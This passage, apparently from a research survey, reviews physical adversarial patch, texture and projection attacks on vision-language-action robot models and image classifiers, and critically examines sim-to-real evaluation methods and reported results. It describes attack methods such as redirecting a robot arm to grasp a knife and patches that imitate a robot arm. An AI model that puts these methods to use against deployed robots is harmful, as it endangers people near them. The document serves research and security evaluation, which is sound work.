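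The constant error matters most at the start of the optimisation, when the pattern's own effect is close to zero. At the start, the two references pushed many of the pattern's control points in opposite directions, and these points accounted for 48.8% of the gradient's total size. Two unrelated gradients would give about 50%. By the end, the share pushed in opposite directions was 0.85%.

Switching to the same-renderer reference raised the mean drop in success from 31.25 to 43.75 points on π0.5. On π0, which was already failing most tasks, the drop rose only from 60.25 to 62.5 points. When Liu and colleagues repeated the optimisation with four random seeds, the increase on π0.5 averaged 11.9 points but ranged from 1.5 to 18.5.

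They attribute the benefit mainly to better early steps, but these explain only part of it. In a test on two suites, using the same-renderer reference for only the first 500 of 5,000 steps raised the mean drop from 34.3 to 38.0 points. Using it only for the remaining 4,500 steps gave 40.7, and using it throughout gave 48.5. Results varied so much across the three seeds that the order of the two middle figures means little. For the finished pattern, the same-renderer reference gave a less accurate estimate of how much the pattern changed the features in the simulator. Its error was 49% of the true change, compared with 35% for the simulator's reference, whose constant error happened to cancel part of the error that depends on the pattern.

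Either way, a choice about the rendering software alone changed the result on π0.5 by more than a third as much as the surface changes did. Researchers who add an augmentation and change the renderer at the same time could easily attribute the effect to the wrong one.

### One camera or both

In a simulator, one camera can record the optimised cloth while the other records a plain cloth in the same place, which is impossible with a real cloth. Liu and colleagues used this to test π0.5 on the Object suite. The model succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts when both views contained the plain cloth. Success fell by 10 percentage points with the pattern only in the main view, 23 with it only in the wrist view, and 64 with it in both.

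The combined drop is 31 points larger than the sum of the separate ones. In 38 attempts, the robot succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed with it in both, so one clean view was often enough for the model to complete the task. The wrist view's larger effect may reflect the area covered, because the cloth filled about 34% of the wrist image and 12% of the main image. The cloth lay on the floor in this suite, but it took up more of the main view in the suites where it lay on a table, so the relative effects of the two views could be different there.

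Anyone assessing a robot with two cameras therefore needs to project the pattern correctly into both views, because a simulation that leaves out one camera could miss most of the effect.

### Augmentations that studies test only as a group

*Tex3D* optimises the surface of an object the robot handles. Its version of EOT varies the object's pose, the viewpoint, the distance, brightness, contrast and blur together, and its tests of individual components cover other parts of the method. The full attack made OpenVLA fail 88.1% of tasks. The failure rate fell to 65.8% without the step that matches the object's position between the two renderers, and to 76.8% without the step that matches the lighting. Both steps correct known mismatches, so these results are weak evidence about the value of random variation around the correct view.

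*Tex3D* also checks for effects unrelated to optimisation. Drawing an unaltered object with the two-renderer method raised OpenVLA's failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points. On the Spatial suite, the failure rate was 15.6% normally, at most 24.6% with recoloured or noisy objects, and 95.8% with the optimised texture.

Results on other models are less consistent. *Tex3D* reports that textures optimised on OpenVLA caused π0 to fail 34.5 to 44.1% of tasks, compared with under 8% normally. Liu and colleagues used the published *Tex3D* code to optimise a bowl on OpenVLA-OFT and found almost no effect on π0. In 160 attempts with each texture, π0 succeeded 148 times with the original bowl, 154 times with an unoptimised texture that had gone through the same processing, and 151 times with the optimised texture. Both results can be right, because the source models differed and Liu and colleagues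 tested only a bowl.

*UniTexture* optimises one texture for all ten tasks in a suite, using the object positions and camera views in recorded scenes. Its controls show why each model needs its own baseline. With a bowl from the Spatial suite, OpenVLA succeeded in 77% of attempts when the renderer drew the original texture, 53% with random noise and 25% with the optimised texture. Noise alone produced almost half of the drop. For π0.5 the figures were 99%, 98% and 40%, so noise had practically no effect.

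*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small patterned sphere as the adversarial object, and its attack needs no gradients from the model. The attack adds a random change to the pattern, subtracts the same change, and compares how the robot behaves in the two cases. The optimisation also applies rotation, rescaling, shifts, and contrast and brightness changes together. In simulation, the sphere lowered average task success by 31.2 to 39.9% for two VLA models. However, the published pseudocode adds the random change after rotating and shifting the pattern, then updates the original pattern without reversing the rotation or shift. If the actual code does the same, many updates go to the wrong pixels, and the augmentations could even have weakened the attack.

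*RefCloth*, *UniTexture* and the main experiments of *Tex3D* do not give separate results for scale, perspective, colour jitter and occlusion. *AdvScene* separates geometric changes from blur, noise and compression, but treats the geometric changes as a group. Ye and colleagues likewise use homographies and colour calibration together in their test with a printed patch. These studies are therefore not enough to rank the individual augmentations for robot attacks.

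Computing time is probably one reason. Testing four augmentations in every combination requires 16 optimised patterns, or 64 with four random seeds each, and each pattern must then be tested in hundreds of simulated attempts. Yang and colleagues report that their optimisation took about a week on one graphics processor.

### From real images to a simulator

Some studies change the images used for optimisation instead of the augmentations. *When Robots Obey the Patch* compares patches optimised on simulated images with patches optimised on BridgeData V2, a large collection of real robot recordings. It calls the second kind "physical" but tests both in the LIBERO simulator. The patch from simulated images reduced the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%, while the patch from real images reduced it to 40.25%. The two patches also came from different versions of OpenVLA,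 so the images may not explain the whole gap.

A better objective can nearly eliminate this loss. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a VLA model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. Its optimiser weakens the internal features that represent the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm. The researchers optimised a patch on real BridgeData V2 images and tested it in LIBERO on twelve models, four from each of three families.

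The patch caused an average failure rate of 63.7%, compared with 13% normally. Earlier attacks optimised on the same real images reached 18 to 21%, less than the 23.5% for a simple picture of a robot arm. A patch that Fu and colleagues made from simulated images averaged 64.8% on the same twelve models, so their method's average was about one point lower with real images. The strongest earlier attack dropped from 42.7% with simulated images to 18.7% with real ones.

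Failure rates varied widely around this average between model families. The OpenVLA models failed almost every time and UniVLA failed 73.5% of the time on average, but CronusVLA, which normally failed 8.3% of the time, averaged only 17.8%. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the objective that weakens the real arm's features, the attack lost most of its effect. The attack seems to withstand the change of images largely because the patch imitates a robot arm, which looks much the same in photographs and in simulation.

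A physical attack has to transfer in the opposite direction, from simulated images to a real camera. Fu and colleagues' patch was also digitally overlaid on the test images, so it was never printed or photographed.

### A second simulator, and a first comparison on hardware

Even moving to another simulator can change the result considerably. Liu and colleagues tested their tablecloth on X-VLA, a model with a different kind of vision network. In LIBERO, the pattern lowered X-VLA's success rate only from 97.65% with a plain cloth to 91.4%. A pattern optimised on X-VLA lowered it to 20.75%, so the model was vulnerable to patterned cloths, though not very vulnerable to the first pattern.

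They then placed the original pattern in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with two-armed robots, where a version of X-VLA had to handle a bottle. Success was 85.2% without a cloth, 53.1% with a plain cloth, 46.1% and 54.7% with two random cloths, and 14.1% with the optimised one. The optimised pattern therefore lowered success by 39 points relative to the plain cloth, compared with about 6 points for X-VLA in LIBERO. Liu and colleagues note that X-VLA's training for these tasks included no tablecloths, which may explain why even the plain one lowered success so much.

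They did not print the cloth. In their simulations it lay perfectly flat and stayed in place, and every colour in the file could be reproduced. They suggest testing real lighting, fabric deformation and camera calibration next.

*Tex3D* compares attacks with and without EOT as a whole on a real robot arm. An ordinary flat patch made the robot fail in 40.8 to 50.8% of trials, depending on the patch's position. With EOT, the range was 49.8 to 56.6%, and with the textured object it was 66.8 to 67.6%. EOT thus raised the low end of the range by 9 points and the high end by about 6. With 100 trials per task, a difference of that size at any single position could easily be due to chance.

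## Experiments with printed objects, projectors and reconstructed scenes

Researchers can test simulated camera variation against real optics without a robot by printing a pattern and photographing it. A camera can record the pattern from hundreds of positions in an afternoon, while a robot arm might manage only a few dozen attempts at a task. However, these experiments yield only a classifier's label or a detector's confidence, so they do not show how a robot would move.

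### The turtle and the baseball

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* describes the first three-dimensional physical adversarial objects. The researchers used EOT to colour a 3D-printed turtle and baseball so that a classifier would label them "rifle" and "espresso" respectively, labels they had picked at random.

The simulation drew each object in any orientation against plain backgrounds, at distances that varied by only about 20%. It varied colour much more, to allow for differences in lighting and printing. It multiplied all colour values by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, then multiplied the red, green and blue channels by separate random factors between 0.7 and 1.3. A red value of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could therefore end up anywhere from 0.14 to 1.04 before clipping. The simulation also added random offsets and camera noise. The researchers had found that colours varied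 from one 3D print to the next, so a colour mapping measured on one print might not have fitted another.

They then took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down. The table compares the results with the average over the 200 simulated pairs of object and target label.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
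| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Simulated objects, average | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time, so the colouring caused the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver" and then "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The target rate alone therefore understates how often the pattern still affected the classifier after printing.

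The differences in the table, 1 point for the turtle and 24 for the baseball, do not reliably measure how much success fell between simulation and the photographs, because the researchers give no simulated rate for the two printed textures. Success in simulation varied widely between pairs, so the baseball may have been a harder case. The researchers had also optimised the printed textures over a wider range of colour errors than the 200 simulated ones, and they took the photographs by hand, not at random positions. They did not print a texture optimised without the colour errors, so the experiment cannot show which parts of the transformation distribution were necessary.

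### Putting the camera inside the optimisation

Random colour errors stand in for the unknown colour changes that the printer, lamp and camera introduce. Ye and colleagues' colour calibration, covered earlier, measures those changes once. A third option is to photograph the real pattern at every step, as Xu and colleagues did with a printer. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* does this with a projector, which can show a new pattern almost immediately. In its method, PAPLA, the projector displays the current pattern on an object, a camera photographs the scene, and an existing attack algorithm uses the photograph to update the pattern. The photograph already includes the effects of the lens, lamp and surface, so the attacker doesn't have to model them.

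The researchers first measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect remains after printing. They optimised patches digitally for five objects and two object detectors, then printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. The detectors' average confidence in the objects was 0.97 without patches, 0.66 with digital patches and 0.90 with printed patches, so the printed patches had less than a quarter of the digital effect.

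To find out why, they compared digital patches with photographs of the printed copies, using three patches and three cameras. On average, 99.3% of pixels differed. They also photographed an unchanged scene four times at 30-second intervals, and 78.3% of pixels differed from one photograph to the next. The table gives averages for each camera. The total difference is the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences.

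| Camera | Pixels changed by printing | Total difference from printing | Pixels changed between repeat photographs | Total difference between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo camera | 99.4% | 15,552 | 89.5% | 10,066 |
| Phone | 99.2% | 11,755 | 73.6% | 4,880 |
| Dashboard camera | 99.4% | 15,349 | 71.7% | 9,847 |

The percentages exaggerate the change because a pixel that moves from 120 to 121 counts as changed, and almost any two photographs differ by that much. The totals are more informative, but they grow with the number of pixels, so they are a poor basis for ranking the cameras. On the phone, printing changed the picture about 2.4 times as much as waiting 30 seconds did, but on the other two cameras the ratio was only about 1.5. Some of what looks like printing error may therefore be ordinary variation between photographs, which calibration cannot remove.

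The researchers conclude from these measurements that patches must be optimised in the physical world to work there. Their laboratory results appear to support this strongly. With one attack algorithm and a single lens, a detector's confidence for a stop sign was 1.00 with printed patches and 0 with PAPLA. The corresponding figures were 0.96 and 0.16 for a model car, 0.86 and 0.26 for a potted plant, and 0.65 and 0.15 for a cup.

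However, the digitally optimised patches were printed, while the physically optimised ones were projected. Compared with a photograph of the bare object, the printed patches changed the picture by a total of 6,606 on average and the projected ones by 26,296, about four times as much. This larger change could explain some of PAPLA's advantage. Projecting the digitally optimised patches would have separated the effect of projection from that of physical optimisation, but the researchers only printed them. They also ran the digital attacks at their default settings, so the results do not show that physical feedback beats a well-calibrated simulation.

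Updating the pattern from feedback also cannot compensate for a dark surface, which absorbs most of the projected light. The researchers optimised a new pattern for each of six cups that differed only in colour. The detector's confidence fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 46% on the orange cup and 45% on the blue one.

### Does feedback fit only one room?

Optimising a pattern through one camera in one position does nothing to ensure that it works from another. PAPLA's photographs include the true effects of the lamp and lens, but only from that camera's view. In EOT terms, they are very accurate samples from a very narrow distribution of transformations.

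PAPLA's stereo tests give a hint of this. The camera had two lenses side by side, and the researchers used whichever gave the higher confidence. The four scores rose from 0 to 0.13, 0.16 to 0.59, 0.26 to 0.50 and 0.15 to 0.53. Taking the higher of two scores always favours the detector somewhat, but a pattern that worked equally well through both lenses would not have lost this much effectiveness. Even so, three of the four scores stayed well below those for the printed patches.

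The study's largest experiment used the model car and covered 81 combinations of projector, room light, distance and angle. The researchers found no significant effect of room light and describe the method as robust to it. But they optimised a fresh pattern for every combination, so the results show where feedback can find a working pattern, not whether a finished pattern still works when the room light changes. Turning the car by 20 degrees cut the median drop in confidence from 45% to between 6% and 11%, even with a fresh pattern. The attack was stronger at greater distance, the reverse of the usual effect, with a median drop of under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance the detector could not find the car even without a pattern, so at 1.5 metres it was probably close to failing anyway.

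*VIPA* tests the dependence on viewpoint directly. It also projects a pattern, but optimises it entirely in a simulation fitted to photographs of the actual scene. The researchers photograph the object from 18 positions under several projected patterns, and software uses these photographs to estimate the object's shape and material and the projector's response. They project the optimised pattern with the real projector only once it is finished.

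For three scenes, the researchers varied how many of the 18 viewpoints the optimiser used. They then photographed each result from 20 new positions and ran three classifiers on the pictures.

| Viewpoints used in optimisation | Any label other than the usual one | Attacker's chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

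All five patterns, including the single-view one, were optimised with the same fitted model of the projector and camera. An accurate optical model was therefore not enough on its own, and varying the viewpoint multiplied targeted success by five. The patterns optimised over more views also changed the colours slightly more, by 1.6 units on a perceptual scale instead of 1.4 to 1.5, but this difference seems too small to explain the gain. The untargeted column may overstate the attack's effect, because it counts every picture that a classifier labels differently from its most common label for the scene, and some of those pictures might have received another label without any attack.

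The results also depended on the scene. On five other scenes, the full method reached 74.9% for any other label and 32.0% for the chosen one. *VIPA*'s simulation fails on dark surfaces and complicated shapes such as a leafy plant.

Physical feedback from photographs captures the colour and light of a particular place, which random jitter can only approximate, while simulation supplies viewpoints that nobody has photographed. *VIPA* combines the two, but an attacker needs access to the scene, about 15 minutes of computing to fit the simulation and another 30 to 45 minutes for the attack. The object must also stay still throughout, since even a slight movement can force the attacker to start again.

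### One patch in a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene* keeps one finished patch fixed on an object in a real scene and systematically moves the camera to measure where the attack works. A handful of photographs can be misleading, because an attacker might publish only the ones in which the patch works, and even an honest researcher tends to photograph it from the front.

The method starts with many ordinary photographs of a scene. Software uses a technique called Gaussian splatting to turn them into a three-dimensional model made of small, soft-edged blobs of colour, which it can draw from new positions. An existing attack algorithm optimises a patch for one of the original views, called the anchor view. To place the patch in the model, the software recolours blobs that already lie on the object's surface and adds smaller ones for fine detail. It keeps the new blobs close to the surface because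 a patch that floated in front of the object would look right only from the anchor view. It also penalises any change to the rest of the scene.

If $\theta$ describes the camera's position, direction and zoom, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the result is a set of conditions that *AdvScene* calls the operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta\mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

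Here $\Theta$ contains all the test conditions. For untargeted attacks and attacks meant to hide an object from a detector, the researchers subtract the failure rate for the same views without the patch.

To check the reconstruction, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object about 305 times on average. They rendered the reconstructed scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they tried the usual shortcut of warping the flat patch to fit each view and pasting it into a picture of the clean scene. The figures are the share of pictures in which a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

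| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | *AdvScene* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
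| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Testing these patches only from the front and within 3 metres would give a success rate of a little over 60%. The rate was 20 to 25% from beyond 3 metres and almost zero from close up at a steep angle. However, it did not fall smoothly with angle. Between 1 and 3 metres, the steepest views were the most successful, perhaps because the photographs in different rows showed different objects.

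The overall success rates make both simulations look more accurate than they are. *AdvScene* reports 99.3% agreement with the printed patches, but this reflects only the 0.7-point gap between overall rates of 46.0% and 45.3%. By the same measure, the pasted patch scores 93.5%, although it was wrong by 60 points for close, steep views. The unweighted average error over the eight rows was about 6 points for *AdvScene* and 19 for the pasted patch. *AdvScene* overstated success by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres. The researchers suggest that small reconstruction errors matter more when the object covers few pixels. The comparison also does not test whether two methods with equal rates in a row succeed in the same pictures.

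After this check, the researchers ran larger tests on 59 reconstructed scenes centred on everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs. They rendered 2,457 images of each scene, varying nine aspects of the view one at a time. Targeted attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view, and their success rate fell sharply as the camera turned, moved around the object or changed its distance from the object. Rolling the camera about its line of sight mattered less because it hardly alters the patch's size or shape in the image. Larger patches worked more often but failed in the same kinds of views.

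In the driving scenes, the effect often depended on which way the camera moved. A car passes a road sign on one side, so moving the camera one way gives a flatter view of the sign and moving it the other way gives a steeper one. Reporting a single angle as the limit of an attack leaves out this difference.

The range of simulated changes also affected the results of these tests. Patches optimised only for the anchor view almost never succeeded from other views. Mild random changes helped slightly and strong ones helped a lot, but even stronger ones gave no consistent further gain. This fits the theory that widening the distribution eventually does as much harm as good.

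By contrast, changing the weight of the printable-colour penalty made little difference. However, *AdvScene* builds the patch into the scene from its digital image, without printing errors, glare or changes in light, so its tests cannot measure the benefit of keeping colours printable. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the poor results of patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression. *AdvScene* therefore provides good evidence that geometric augmentation is necessary, but only weak evidence that photometric augmentation is unnecessary.

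### Distance, light and the choice of measure

Tests with ordinary photographs support *AdvScene*'s result on distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 types of patch in 540 phone pictures taken at several distances, angles and light levels. The detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Distant objects are normally harder to detect, so the rise suggests that the patches lost strength faster than the objects lost detail. The patches were also less effective in stronger light.

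In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) argue that patches become less effective with distance because neighbouring colours mix as the patch shrinks in the image. Their optimiser groups similar neighbouring pixels into larger areas, which survive this mixing better. They report that the resulting gains in digital tests carried over to physical ones. EOT over distance also tends to produce such coarse patterns.

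Whether an augmentation appears to work can depend on the measure of success. Woo and Lee optimised patches against an aerial car detector, first with random scaling, rotation, brightness and contrast, then with simulated weather such as rain, fog and snow added. In digital tests with a patch on the car's roof, adding weather reduced the average drop in the detector's confidence from 72.6% to 53.8%, but it also lowered the detector's average precision from 6.0% to 4.1%, which means a stronger attack. The results conflicted in the same way for both other patch layouts. Only the confidence measure supports Woo and Lee's conclusion that weather augmentation does not help.

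The ranking of their patch layouts reversed after printing, but the table reporting this cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. If the printed figures come from that study's patches, the reversal could reflect a difference between patches as well as the effect of printing.

### From separate pictures to a moving robot

The photographs show that a pattern can survive real printing, light and lenses over a useful range of views, though this range is often much narrower than a frontal test suggests. They are much weaker evidence of what a robot would do. A classifier chooses from a list of labels, so a small change in its scores can turn "turtle" into "rifle", whereas a VLA model outputs a movement, which the same picture might alter by a few millimetres or not at all. Confidence scores are even harder to interpret. PAPLA's digital patches lowered average confidence to 0.66, but at that average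 a system that accepts any detection above 0.5 would still have found most objects.

A robot's camera views are also not a random sample. Tabletop arms work mainly at distances under a metre, where the printed patches in *AdvScene* succeeded in 62.6% of frontal pictures and 0.2% of steep ones. A wrist camera that descends straight towards a patch could therefore record mostly successful views, while one that approaches from the side could record almost none. The robot's first few wrong movements could also turn the camera away from the patch, which may end the attack, or bring it closer, which may strengthen the attack. Separate photographs cannot distinguish these cases because they leave out the closed loop between the robot's movements and its camera views.

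Robots create another problem for projected patterns. An arm that reaches into the beam casts a shadow on the object, and part of the pattern falls on the arm instead. Unlike a printed pattern, which moves with the object, a projected one no longer lines up once the gripper lifts the object, and neither PAPLA nor *VIPA* can follow a moving target.

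## Trials with printed patterns in front of real robot arms

Trials on a real arm run in a closed loop, and each attempt ends with the task either completed or not. They are slow because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, so most published rates come from 15 to 100 trials.

### The first printed patches against a VLA robot

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* was one of the earliest attempts to define attacks specifically for VLA models. It attacked versions of OpenVLA, which outputs seven values at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it. The model picks each movement value from 256 evenly spaced options. Neighbouring options differ by only about 0.007, so an attack that only changes the model's answer, which is enough to fool an image classifier,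 may hardly affect the arm.

The researchers therefore optimised for the size or direction of the error. In simulation, their strongest patch made the robots fail every task, compared with failure rates of 23.5% without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. A targeted version held a single output at zero. When that output controlled movement along any of the three axes, the robots failed in more than 99% of attempts. When it controlled rotation about one axis, they failed in 67.6%. The researchers attribute this lower rate to tasks that the robots can complete without that rotation.

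The researchers simulated camera variation only with the random skew and rotation described earlier, and did not vary size, perspective or colour. Later work, including *When Robots Obey the Patch*, reused the same skew and rotation.

The researchers ran 100 physical trials across three tasks, using a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam. They report an attack success rate of just over 43%, compared with 100% in simulation, and say the patches needed no further adaptation for the real world.

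The difference between 100% and 43% may not directly measure the sim-to-real gap, because the main text gives no failure rate for the arm without a patch. The introduction also describes the 43% as an increase in the failure rate, while the results describe it as an attack success rate. If the arm failed in 20% of trials without a patch, an increase of 43 points would bring the total failure rate to 63%. If 43% were instead the total failure rate, the patch would have added only 23 points.

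The robot's appearance may also have affected the results. Some of the patches closely resembled robot arm joints. The researchers suspect that models trained on few robots and camera positions learn to rely on how the arm looks. If so, a patch could weaken beside an arm that looks different from those in the training data, even if the printer and camera reproduced the patch perfectly.

### A patch that faces the camera

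Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran a larger test and also measured the robot's normal performance. They assume the attacker can observe only the beginning of a task, so they optimise the patch on the first 10 to 40 images. For the physical test, they mounted a printed patch on a rigid support, roughly facing an overhead camera, and ran OpenVLA on a ROKAE arm.

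The arm attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, its success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The patch eliminated about 83% of the real arm's successes on the first task and 86% on the second. In simulation, when the optimiser had 30 images, the attack raised OpenVLA's failure rate from its usual 23.5% to 81%, eliminating about three quarters of its successes. The effect was therefore at least as strong on hardware as in simulation, although the tasks differed.

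The attack as described includes no random views, colour calibration or other simulated camera variation. Evidently, a printed patch can disrupt a robot without such variation when the patch faces a fixed camera, because its size and shape in the image then hardly change. The test provides no evidence about steep angles or moving cameras.

It also had no plain sheet as a control. *Hidden in Plain Sight* found that, in simulation, an unoptimised patch raises OpenVLA's failure rate by about 5 points if it contains random noise and by 16 points if it is an ordinary-looking picture. A real sheet on a stand could have a larger effect, for instance by casting a shadow, but the effect would have to be several times larger than in simulation to explain drops of 50 and 60 points.

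### Redirecting the robot to another object

Making a robot complete a different task is harder than making it fail. Huang and colleagues attempted the former with TRAP, which targets VLA models that produce intermediate reasoning before they act. In one of these models, GraspVLA, the reasoning includes a box around the object to be grasped.

In a test of how much the reasoning matters, GraspVLA received the reasoning for one object and an instruction that named another. It grasped the object from the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never grasped the one named in the instruction. A patch that reliably moves the box should therefore control the arm.

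In simulation, GraspVLA completed the attacker's task in 75.84% of trials, and in 75.20% when the objects lay in arrangements that the optimiser had not used. With random noise in place of the patch, the rate was 0.32%, so the robot rarely completes the attacker's task by accident. A plain-sheet control is therefore less important here than in a test that counts every failure as a successful attack.

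In the physical test, Huang and colleagues told a Franka arm, observed by a front and a side camera, to pick up a carrot. The patch was meant to make it pick up a knife instead. When the patch lay flat and unobstructed on the table, at least one reasoning step changed in 13 of 15 trials, but the arm completed the attacker's task in only 5.

The two figures differ so much partly because altering one step is a very weak criterion. If a grasp required five correctly placed boxes in a row, and the patch moved each one independently with a probability of 80%, at least one box would move in practically every trial, but all five would move in only 33%. In fact, two of the 15 trials had no altered step, so the patch's failures probably clustered in particular trials instead of occurring independently at each step.

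Huang and colleagues then tested larger patterned cloths with objects standing on them that hid part of the pattern. The attack succeeded in 19 of 50 trials with a cloth they had optimised pixel by pixel, and in 17 of 50 with one that a small neural network had generated to look smoother and more natural.

### Why the drop is not a pure camera effect

TRAP's result fell from 75.84% in simulation to 33% on the table. Printing and photography may not explain the whole drop, because Huang and colleagues changed several other things at the same time.

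The most important difference is camouflage. For the real-world tests, the optimiser also had to keep the pattern smooth and make it resemble a chosen picture. The simulated tests left out these requirements because they were meant to measure only the attack's strength. Camouflage rules out many patterns that might work better, so a camouflaged patch could have scored well below 75.84% in simulation too. Huang and colleagues give no simulated success rate for the patches they printed.

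The tasks also differed. The simulated figure is an average over five pairs of objects, such as milk and salad dressing, each with its own patch, while the physical figures all come from the carrot and the knife. The study also does not report how often the real arm picked up the knife when asked to. If it succeeded in only 60% of trials, even a perfect attack would probably not do much better, and a rate of 33% would be more than half of the maximum.

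Huang and colleagues had measured the homography and the colour changes for that particular installation, which helped the attack. The 33% therefore already includes corrections for much of the camera pipeline, and an outsider without those measurements might do worse.

Some trials also appear to have failed for reasons other than the camera. In some, a large arm movement produced images very different from those used to optimise the patch. In others, GraspVLA drew its box around the patch instead of the knife. Huang and colleagues suggest that the patch had taken on colours and textures like the green knife's. In these cases, the pattern survived printing and photography, but the attack failed because the pattern attracted the robot to the wrong place.

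The cloths' success rates of 38% and 34% match the rate for the uncovered patch, but the cloths had about six times its area, and larger patches worked better in simulation. The results therefore do not show that covering a pattern leaves the attack just as effective. In simulation, hiding even a tenth of a patch nearly disabled the attack on GraspVLA. Huang and colleagues also show the cloth working under different lighting and with objects moved, added or removed, but they give only examples, without counts.

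### When the attacked robot leaves the recorded path

An attacker who wants a robot to do a particular task usually starts with recordings of the robot doing that task normally. The optimiser adjusts the pattern until the model outputs the recorded movements when given the recorded images. Ye and colleagues show that an attack can match the movements closely on these images and still fail. In one simulated scene, three other perturbations matched the recorded movements better than theirs, but only theirs succeeded when the robot ran.

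The reason is that an imperfect pattern pushes the arm slightly off the recorded path, where it encounters images that the recordings do not contain. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let $d_t$ be the arm's distance from the recorded path after $t$ steps, let $e$ be the error that the pattern leaves at each step, and suppose that

$$d_{t+1}=(1+a)\,d_t+e$$

where $a$ describes how the policy under attack responds to an existing deviation. If $a$ is negative, the policy corrects the deviation, and if $a$ is positive, it magnifies it. With $e$ at 1 mm and the arm starting on the path, the distances after 30 steps are:

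| Response to a deviation | $a$ | Distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a fifth of it at each step | −0.2 | 5 mm |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0 | 30 mm |
| Magnifies it by a tenth at each step | 0.1 | 164 mm |

On the recorded images $d$ is zero, so all three cases have the same error of 1 mm per step. Only images taken off the path can distinguish them. A low average error can also hide a failure at a critical moment. For example, if the arm misses the object, the placing movements that follow are useless however accurate they are.

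Ye and colleagues' method, TRACO, accounts for the situations that the robot reaches under attack. They tested this part of the method on its own with a model called PI. Across 50 combinations of task and object layout, it reduced the average error in those situations by 30%, and the error fell in 42 of the 50. It also raised the success rate of patch attacks against the same model from 50.4% to 64.8% on the layouts used in the optimisation and from 49.6% to 62.4% on new ones.

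The benefit depends on the type of attack. The full method raised the average success rate over five models from 46.9% to 85.2% for faint digital changes to the whole image, but only from 46.6% to 53.5% for patches. For one of the five models, the success rate with patches fell from 23.6% to 19.2%. Drift from the recorded path is evidently an obstacle for attackers, but it may not be the main one when the pattern has to fit into a small part of the image.

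Ye and colleagues ran the physical test on a small SO-101 arm. Without a patch, the arm followed instructions to pick up a toy bee in 15 of 15 trials and a watch in 14 of 15. They then put a printed patch in view and told the arm to pick up the bee. It picked up the watch instead in 8 of 15 trials with the TRACO patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch optimised only on recordings.

The arm could pick up the watch almost every time, so a lack of ability cannot explain the failures, though it might in the TRAP test. In simulation, TRACO patches against the same type of policy succeeded in 50.8% of trials on familiar layouts and 48.0% on new ones, close to the 53.3% on the real arm. The tasks and robots were different, so this doesn't prove that calibration closed the gap, but there is no sign of a drop as large as TRAP's.

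### Small demonstrations and a misleading column heading

*When Robots Obey the Patch* includes a physical test in which the attacker did not have the robot's model. The robot attempted three tasks three times each, with the patch in different positions, and failed every time. If it normally succeeded half the time, the probability of nine failures in a row would be 0.2%. The patch was therefore probably responsible, but the test did not include a plain sheet for comparison, so it is unclear whether the printed pattern caused the failures or any unfamiliar object would have done so.

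*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes DURA, an attack that uses an image generator to make patches that look like ordinary pictures. In the physical test, a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch came into view, continued when someone removed it, and stopped again when the patch returned. The model, instruction and robot stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the sheet's presence stopped the arm. Showing that the printed pattern was responsible would have required a comparison with a blank sheet in the same place. The paper does not report the number of trials.

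DURA's main results table has a column headed "Physical", with success rates of 100% for attackers who know the model's parameters and 79.3% for those who see only its outputs. The researchers measured these rates in a simulator, using patches they had optimised on recordings of real robots. *When Robots Obey the Patch* uses "Physical" in the same way, and the usage goes back to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. The failure rates without a patch are identical in the "Simulated" and "Physical" columns because both describe the same simulated robots.

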